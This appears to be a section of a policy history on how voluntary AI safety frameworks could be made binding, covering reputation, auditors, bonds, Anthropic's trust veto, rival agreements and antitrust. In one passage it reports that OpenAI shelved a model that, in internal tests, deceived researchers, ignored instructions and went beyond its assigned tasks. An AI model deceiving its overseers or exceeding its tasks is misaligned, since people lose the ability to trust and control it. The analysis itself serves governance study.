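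The "voluntary" in the paper's title therefore refers to making a promise, not keeping it. Han and colleagues emphasise that the promises need enforcement and suggest that damage to a developer's public reputation might provide it. Their result supports today's frameworks only if that damage would slow a developer down about as much as the punishment in the model does.

The model also leaves out the public. In the model, a disaster hurts only the developer that caused it, so the group can be better off running a risk of nearly one in three. Counting harm to bystanders would make safe work better for everyone at much lower levels of risk, but it would give developers no more reason to choose it. In earlier work on the same race, adding enough developers also eliminates the range in which they work safely without any rules.

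### Share sales and approaching laws

Selling shares to the public could strengthen a company's promise. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn for years ahead, so a scandal that threatens future trust can cost shareholders money the same day. A listed company must also disclose more, which makes a breach easier to notice. Anthropic evidently thinks reputation matters to investors. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* that the risks the company listed for them include damage to the reputation of its chief executive, Dario Amodei.

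But investors respond to harm that affects the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing barely covers the risks to everyone else. If dropping a pause would save a company 10 and cost the public 15, the company's share price might well rise. Shareholders who expect to sell within a year may also care less about the distant future than the founders do. At Anthropic, shareholders will have little say, because a special share lets the founders largely run the company as long as enough of them stay. That helps if the founders are patient, but it also means shareholders who wanted a promise kept could do little except sell.

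The prospect of regulation gives developers another reason to behave well, since lawmakers may write lighter rules for an industry that seems to keep its promises. This part of *V* lasts only while lawmakers are undecided. Developers gain less from good behaviour once a law is certain to pass, or once the government has credibly promised never to pass one. A developer may still want a good record if it expects the same officials to enforce the new law.

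### Who can make a developer pay

Employees are in the best position to punish a broken promise, because they may learn of it first and a developer cannot quickly replace its best researchers. In *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, Levin finds that promises to a whole workforce bind a firm more strongly than promises to individuals, but are harder to adjust when circumstances change. A published framework resembles a promise to the whole staff, which helps explain why employees care about revisions and why managers complain of rigidity. But employees who leave cannot take the model with them, and those who own shares may profit from the release that a pause would delay.

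Customers provide most of the money but have weaker reasons to withhold it. A bank might cancel its subscription after a leak of its own data. It is much less likely to cancel over a skipped test of whether the developer's model can help with biological weapons, because the bank gets only a tiny share of the protection that test provides.

When a developer weakens its safety policy, rivals can hire its unhappy staff and advertise their own better record. But a rival may prefer to weaken its own policy too, because the first developer's change makes that easier.

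Governments can refuse to buy from a developer or regulate it more strictly, but they do not always want the promise kept. Anthropic's filing lists the Pentagon among its risks because of a dispute over limits the company wanted to place on Claude. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that Anthropic had sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk, and an appeals court upheld the designation in September. These limits are separate from the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework, but the case shows that a powerful customer can make *V* negative by punishing a company for keeping to its principles.

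### What companies did after promising the White House

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and no one set up a way to monitor them, so the companies' main incentive to keep them was their reputation.

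Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. They used only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with 13%. The table shows the average for each commitment and the scores of the three developers whose frameworks this history mostly covers.

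| Commitment | Average of 16 companies | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images | 92% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 100% | 86% | 71% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| Testing by red teams | 35% | 100% | 67% | 100% |
| Addressing society's greatest challenges | 35% | 0% | 67% | 67% |
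| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 67% | 33% | 67% |

The average for marking AI-generated content is inflated because companies that make no audio or images received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%. For the security of weights, Wang and colleagues give an average of 17% in their summary and 23% in their results. They list Palantir, a data analysis company, among the companies that scored zero but give it full marks in their table of scores, which accounts for the difference.

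The pattern is roughly what the theory of reputation predicts. All 16 companies described what their models can do, which is also good advertising. Only two showed that they had given their trust and safety teams enough resources or authority, something buyers can hardly see. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may have encouraged them to behave better, but they also had the most money and public attention.

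However, the study measures disclosure, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. A company that protected its model weights well but didn't say so scored zero, even though it is sensible to keep some security details private. The scoring could also be generous. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. The scores also can't show what the companies would have done without the commitments.

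Most of these commitments also demanded less of companies than holding back a finished model would. Companies left much of the evidence unpublished when *G* was small, so there is little reason to expect that reputation alone will make them keep their promises when *G* is large.

### What keeping and breaking promises has cost

Developers have sometimes given up revenue to meet their own standards. After its costly training pause in summer 2026, OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release its GPT-6.1 Astra model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned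 tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

Holding back the model was probably a modest sacrifice. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month, so its customers already had something recent to use, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a worse product, so OpenAI might have held it back even without a promise.

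Evidence that developers lose money when they weaken a promise is harder to find. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, and critics attacked it for months. Its third-quarter revenue was still $17 billion, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Growth had slowed since the spring, but no evidence links the slowdown to the safety policy, and Mowshowitz expected growth to recover by the end of the year.

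So customers do not seem to have punished Anthropic much. Sales figures don't show how many researchers turned down a job there or how many officials now trust its assurances less, and these losses could take years to appear. GovAI has become less critical of the change, which suggests that some of these losses may fade.

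## Terms and institutions that would make weakening harder

When reputation does little to hold a developer to a promise, the promise's own terms or someone outside the company has to do so. In the earlier pause example, the developer gave up the pause because it would lose 10 by pausing but only 4 in reputation by revising the promise. A drafter can try to increase the reputational loss or give part of the decision to someone else.

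### Showing a change and giving notice of it

A redline is a marked-up comparison of the old and new texts. Anthropic has published redlines for most recent versions of its framework. Suppose a developer would gain more than 4 but less than 12 by removing a pause commitment, and would lose 12 if everyone noticed the change. If the chance of that is one in three, the expected loss is 4, so the developer removes the commitment. If a redline made the change certain to be noticed, the loss would be 12 and the developer would keep the commitment. Any developer can publish a redline with almost no effort or expense.

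A redline is little help when a developer rewrites the whole document, because nearly every line is marked. A list of what happened to each old commitment would work better. Zhu had to reconstruct such a list from the published texts, but the developer could write one far more easily. The developer could still label a weakening as a clarification, so readers also need the old versions. Anthropic promises to keep past Roadmaps online, but it makes that promise only for the current version of the policy itself.

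An advance-notice requirement would delay weaker terms, say by 90 days, but let stricter ones apply at once. Employees and officials could object during the delay, while the board might still change its mind. Notice also makes it harder to rewrite a rule for the sake of one model. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after warning that it might be Critical, so under a 90-day rule, any weakening announced after the warning would not have applied to the release.

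A developer could get around this by weakening its terms long before it needs to, though the public would at least have months to respond. Emergencies are a bigger problem, because every developer will want an exception for them and a rival's release can easily look like an emergency. The exception would be safer if using it required an outsider's agreement.

### A default that the developer cannot end alone

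OpenAI's halt at the Critical level lasts until the company fills a gap in its safeguards, and OpenAI itself decides when it has done so. The halt would be stronger if it lasted until someone outside the company had confirmed that the new safeguards were in place.

A milder default than a complete halt might also work better, because a halt gives the developer a strong reason to find that its model has not reached the threshold. If the default were to keep the model inside the company under the strictest security already in use, the developer would lose less from an honest finding. It would still lose sales until it filled the gap, so it would have a reason to do so. This default fails if any text counts as filling the gap, because a single vague page would then be enough.

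### What Anthropic's trust can and cannot veto

Requiring an outsider's consent to amendments comes closest to providing the counterparty that a voluntary framework lacks. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could fill this role if it had more power over the framework's text.

| Matter | The Trust's role under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary risk report | Receives it after the chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer have decided |
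| Risk report that relies heavily on the risks from rivals' models | Must approve it |
| External review | Can demand one, and must approve the reviewers |
| Redactions in a public risk report | Can find them significant, which makes a review compulsory if the report covers "highly capable" models |
| Whether a model has reached a threshold | None stated |
| Whether the commitments about competitors apply | None stated |
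| Changes to the policy | The board consults it |
| Changes to the Roadmap | Receives the Roadmap |

The Trust cannot veto a weaker threshold because the board only has to consult it. The board could give it a veto at one meeting by changing "in consultation with" to "with the approval of". The approval requirement would also have to cover changes to the clause itself, or a later board could delete the clause and then weaken everything else.

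American financial regulation already uses a version of this arrangement. FINRA, a private body that regulates stockbrokers, generally needs approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, to change its rules.

Outside approval works badly if the approver learns only what management chooses to tell it, or shares management's interest in the company's growth. The approver could also be too strict, since a developer that expected the Trust to refuse every amendment would put fewer promises in the policy to begin with.

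### Letting someone else judge the threshold

Anthropic requires external reviewers to understand how safety tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people doing the review may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have close personal relationships with its staff. An organisation that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its income should not get the work. Reviewers receive a nearly complete risk report and may publish their criticism, provided they leave out confidential details.

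But the reviewers only comment on Anthropic's decisions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve the report before the reviewers receive it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. A review is compulsory only if the Trust asks for one, or if the report covers highly capable models and its redactions prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic hopes eventually to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report. About once a year, it also commissions an outside check on whether it followed its procedures, but not on whether its decisions were right.

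A framework could go further and treat a threshold as met unless the reviewer can rule that out. This would relieve the pressure that Karnofsky described, since the people who want to release a model would no longer decide whether it is dangerous. Any developer could adopt the rule if it finds a willing evaluator, but Anthropic notes that there are no well-established organisations for such reviews.

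Evidence from another industry shows that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system on a random group of factories. Auditors were assigned at random and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. AI developers could set up a similar fund, but rechecking would be harder because no instrument measures how much a model helps a would-be attacker.

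### Putting money at stake

With a financial bond, the developer deposits money with a third party and loses the money if it breaks the promise. American coal companies post bonds before they dig and recover them as they restore the land.

In the pause example, any bond above 6 would stop the developer from dropping the pause, because the bond and the lost reputation would together exceed the 10 that pausing costs. A bond of 11 would bring the total to 15, the harm to the public, so the developer would drop the pause only if keeping it cost more than 15. But if a rival's release cut the benefit of the pause to 3, the same bond would make the developer spend 10 to spare the public a harm of 3. An arbitrator could set the amount afterward, though the two sides would then argue about the size of the harm.

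The bond would have to be very large, since a pause that cut Anthropic's third-quarter revenue by a tenth would cost it $1.7 billion. American courts may also refuse to enforce a forfeit out of proportion to any loss one could reasonably expect.

A bond needs a trigger that someone can prove has been met. xAI's old limit on dishonest answers would have worked well, unlike the phrase "sufficiently minimize." If the forfeited money went to a rival, the rival would search hard for breaches but might also invent them. Paying it to the developer's own charity would hardly deter the developer.

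### Agreeing on a process when nobody can specify the result

Sometimes nobody can write the missing term, even if they want to. Ronald Gilson, Charles Sabel and Robert Scott studied companies in this position in *Contracting for Innovation* (2009). In one of their cases, the drug companies Warner-Lambert and Ligand made a research agreement but could not describe a drug they had yet to discover. Their contract instead set out how they would make decisions. A joint committee reviewed the research and had to agree unanimously, and disputes it could not settle went to both companies' senior executives.

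As the partners work together, each learns how capable and honest the other is. If they parted, each would have to start again with someone new, which discourages both from exploiting the other. A court can penalise a company that refuses to take part in the process without having to decide what the research should have produced.

A developer could set up a similar committee with outside evaluators to agree on tests and safeguards for each new model, with a default safeguard if they could not agree. The process would carry over fairly well, but without the same mutual dependence. Warner-Lambert needed Ligand's knowledge, whereas a developer can sell its model without the evaluators unless a law or a large customer requires their approval.

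David Frydlinger and Oliver Hart's *Overcoming Contractual Incompleteness* (2019) proposes a different remedy, in which the parties write guiding principles such as loyalty, equity and honesty into their contract and use them to settle whatever it does not cover. This keeps the two sides' expectations closer together, so a change is less likely to cause the resentment that Hart and Moore described.

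Loyalty here means giving the other side's interests the same weight as one's own. In the pause example, a loyal developer would keep the pause whenever its benefit to the public outweighed its drawbacks, even if the promise was easy to revise. Anthropic has a similar principle in that it aims to ensure that the benefits of its models exceed their costs "from the perspective of the world at large". But Anthropic estimates those costs and benefits itself, whereas the other party to an ordinary contract can object that a decision was disloyal and respond in kind. The principle would mean more if the Trust or a group of employees could raise such an objection and demand a reasoned answer.

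### Promises between rivals

If developers made promises to one another, each would have a counterparty, and the exchange of promises would supply the legal consideration that a framework lacks. The counterparties would be rivals, who understand the technology and have good reason to look for breaches.

Developers also have a reason to release each other from their commitments. Suppose two developers agree to pause, which costs them 10 each and spares the public a harm of 30. Both would gain from cancelling the agreement, because each would save 10 and the public would bear the harm. Requiring the promisee's consent protects the public only if the promisee wants the pause to continue. The agreement would therefore need to require an outside party's approval for any change.

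Anthropic's competitor-contingent commitments are weaker than such an agreement because no rival has promised anything in return. The two that can require a delay apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic now defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is crossed if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means making two years of progress in one, so models that usually became nine times better in a year by some measure would become 81 times better.

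The commitments apply to models, but Anthropic met the threshold in November because of its expected pace of progress, not because of a particular model. The commitments also cover models that Anthropic "will imminently develop", which may resolve this mismatch, but Anthropic decides whether it does.

Under the first commitment, which applies when Anthropic is ahead, Anthropic needs "clear evidence" to start a delay but can end it once it believes its lead is no longer significant. If Anthropic were eight months ahead and considered any lead over three months significant, it would delay for about five months, even if adequate safeguards would take a year. The commitment therefore never requires Anthropic to give up its whole lead for safety.

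The second is unlikely to apply, because it needs strong evidence that all competitors are careful. If Anthropic had an independent 80% chance of getting such evidence about each of four competitors, it would get it about all four only 41% of the time. If every developer adopted the same clause, they could keep their word either by all being careful or by all being careless, because none would have to be careful first. Anthropic tries to address this by promising to invest in "legible demonstrations" of its own safety, which could give rivals a reason to follow.

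The third commitment, about matching a rival's better safeguard, is the most practical of the three because Anthropic only has to learn about one safeguard rather than the rival's whole operation.

Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know whether a commitment applies and will have to use its best judgement. Because both delays depend on evidence, a lack of evidence lets Anthropic proceed. A stricter clause would require it to delay unless it had clear evidence that a competitor was both close and careless. An evaluator with access to several developers could make that finding. Anthropic now makes it itself, and the board can remove the commitments after consulting the Trust.

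### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #83*). The leaders of Amazon and Microsoft, which both have safety frameworks, did not sign.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes an accord with four layers of control. Under the accord, a company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator to assess them too, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

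These measures would fill some of the governance gaps that Stelling and colleagues found, such as the frequent lack of internal audit. But the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work, not whether the company chose strong enough ones. Wheeler, writing for the Brookings Institution, objects in *Trump’s 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (2026) that the companies can still define the scope of their own oversight.

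The accord had no dates until December, when the companies accepted the following deadlines, which appear in Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the auditor, and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

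The auditors may arrive a month before there are any standards to audit against, and they have no deadline for finishing. Each company fills these gaps for itself. A company can also leave the accord freely, since the accord creates no legal duties and Trump called it only morally binding.

The dates still make the accord more useful, because it is easy to prove whether a company has hired an auditor. A company that falsely said it had hired one might also face a deception claim from the Federal Trade Commission. The Commission's chair, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that agreed the dates with the companies.

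### A standards body without a regulator behind it

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a private body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) adds that the body would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors.

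Such a body could supply much of what the frameworks lack. Common tests would make thresholds comparable, and certification could give auditors an income that did not depend on pleasing one developer. But the plan leaves open what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules. The founding companies, which the rules would bind, would presumably decide this.

The companies took FINRA as their model. Most American brokerage firms that deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, so an expelled firm generally loses that business. FINRA also answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The AI companies first wanted federal oversight for their authority too, but the plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. Without a legal duty to belong, a developer could resign from the authority just when a standard became expensive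 to meet. Customers or insurers could discourage this by requiring membership, which would give the authority some of the power that FINRA gets from the law.

### OpenAI's proposal for shared limits

On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

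OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and better models score lower. Perplexity is much easier to verify than "uplift" for a novice, as long as everyone uses the same text and divides it into units the same way. A developer that wanted to stay below a capability limit would prefer text that its model predicts badly, so an independent body would have to choose the text and keep it secret.

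Perplexity is an incomplete measure of danger, because extra training, better tools or many copies working together can make a system more dangerous without improving its prediction of text. OpenAI partly allows for this by proposing that the first threshold depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, but that test again requires judgement.

The proposal has the same if-then form as the frameworks but covers several developers instead of one. OpenAI does not specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules. It says society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence but doesn't name an institution to do so. OpenAI also says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and calls this a commitment. Until someone sets a limit, nobody could show that OpenAI had broken this commitment,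 and any developer can ignore the proposal.

### The problem of competition law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A developer can publish a redline, post a bond or give its own trust a veto without any agreement with a rival, but a joint promise to delay new models carries much more antitrust risk.

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies illegally agreed to slow improvements to competing products. They want an injunction and triple damages. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the plaintiffs rely almost entirely on public statements and do not allege that the safety concerns are fake. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, OpenAI's chief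 executive, Sam Altman, said the company did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's statement as an offer and Altman's as an acceptance.

On that theory, even Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors could look like an offer. Anthropic has a good answer, since a company may lawfully watch its rivals and then decide for itself. But the more firmly developers bind themselves to each other, the more their promises resemble illegal agreements.

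Good motives may not protect AI companies from antitrust law if they agree on safety measures together. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap work would be unsafe. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was harmful. One of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites the case to argue that agencies should not weigh safety against lost competition. Most of the experts oppose a special antitrust exemption, but many want guidance, such as a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan.

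The companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, a request the administration called "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. They may not need one for most safety work. The antitrust lawyer Evan Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law allows more coordination than the debate suggests. Shared test methods and incident reports restrict competition much less than an agreed release date does. It is safer for a government to impose limits on development itself, because companies can obey a law without making an agreement with each other.

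### When the old term is the mistake

A term that is hard to weaken is also hard to correct, which is the best objection to all these designs. Anthropic once required a full assessment after every three months of improvements to a trained model. It found that this forced its teams to test often instead of testing well, and extended the period to six months in 2024. An outsider with a veto might have blocked the change, because testing less often looks like a weakening.

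Some rules can reduce this problem. A developer could replace one safeguard with another at once if a reviewer agreed that the new one protected people at least as well. Only a change that reduced protection would need notice and approval. Each term could also have a fixed review date, with the old version staying in force until the developer and the approver agreed on a new one, so that the developer could not escape a term by letting it expire.

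Someone still has to decide which changes are corrections. Anthropic revised its threshold for automated research in April and July 2026, saying the threshold had been difficult to apply. In July it clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI sped up research but overall progress stayed constant because other sources had slowed. Anthropic's reason is plausible, since the threshold is meant to detect progress that feeds on itself. But the change also ruled out one way of meeting the threshold, four months before Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in another way. An independent reviewer might well have approved the revision, which would have given outsiders more than Anthropic's word that it was a correction.
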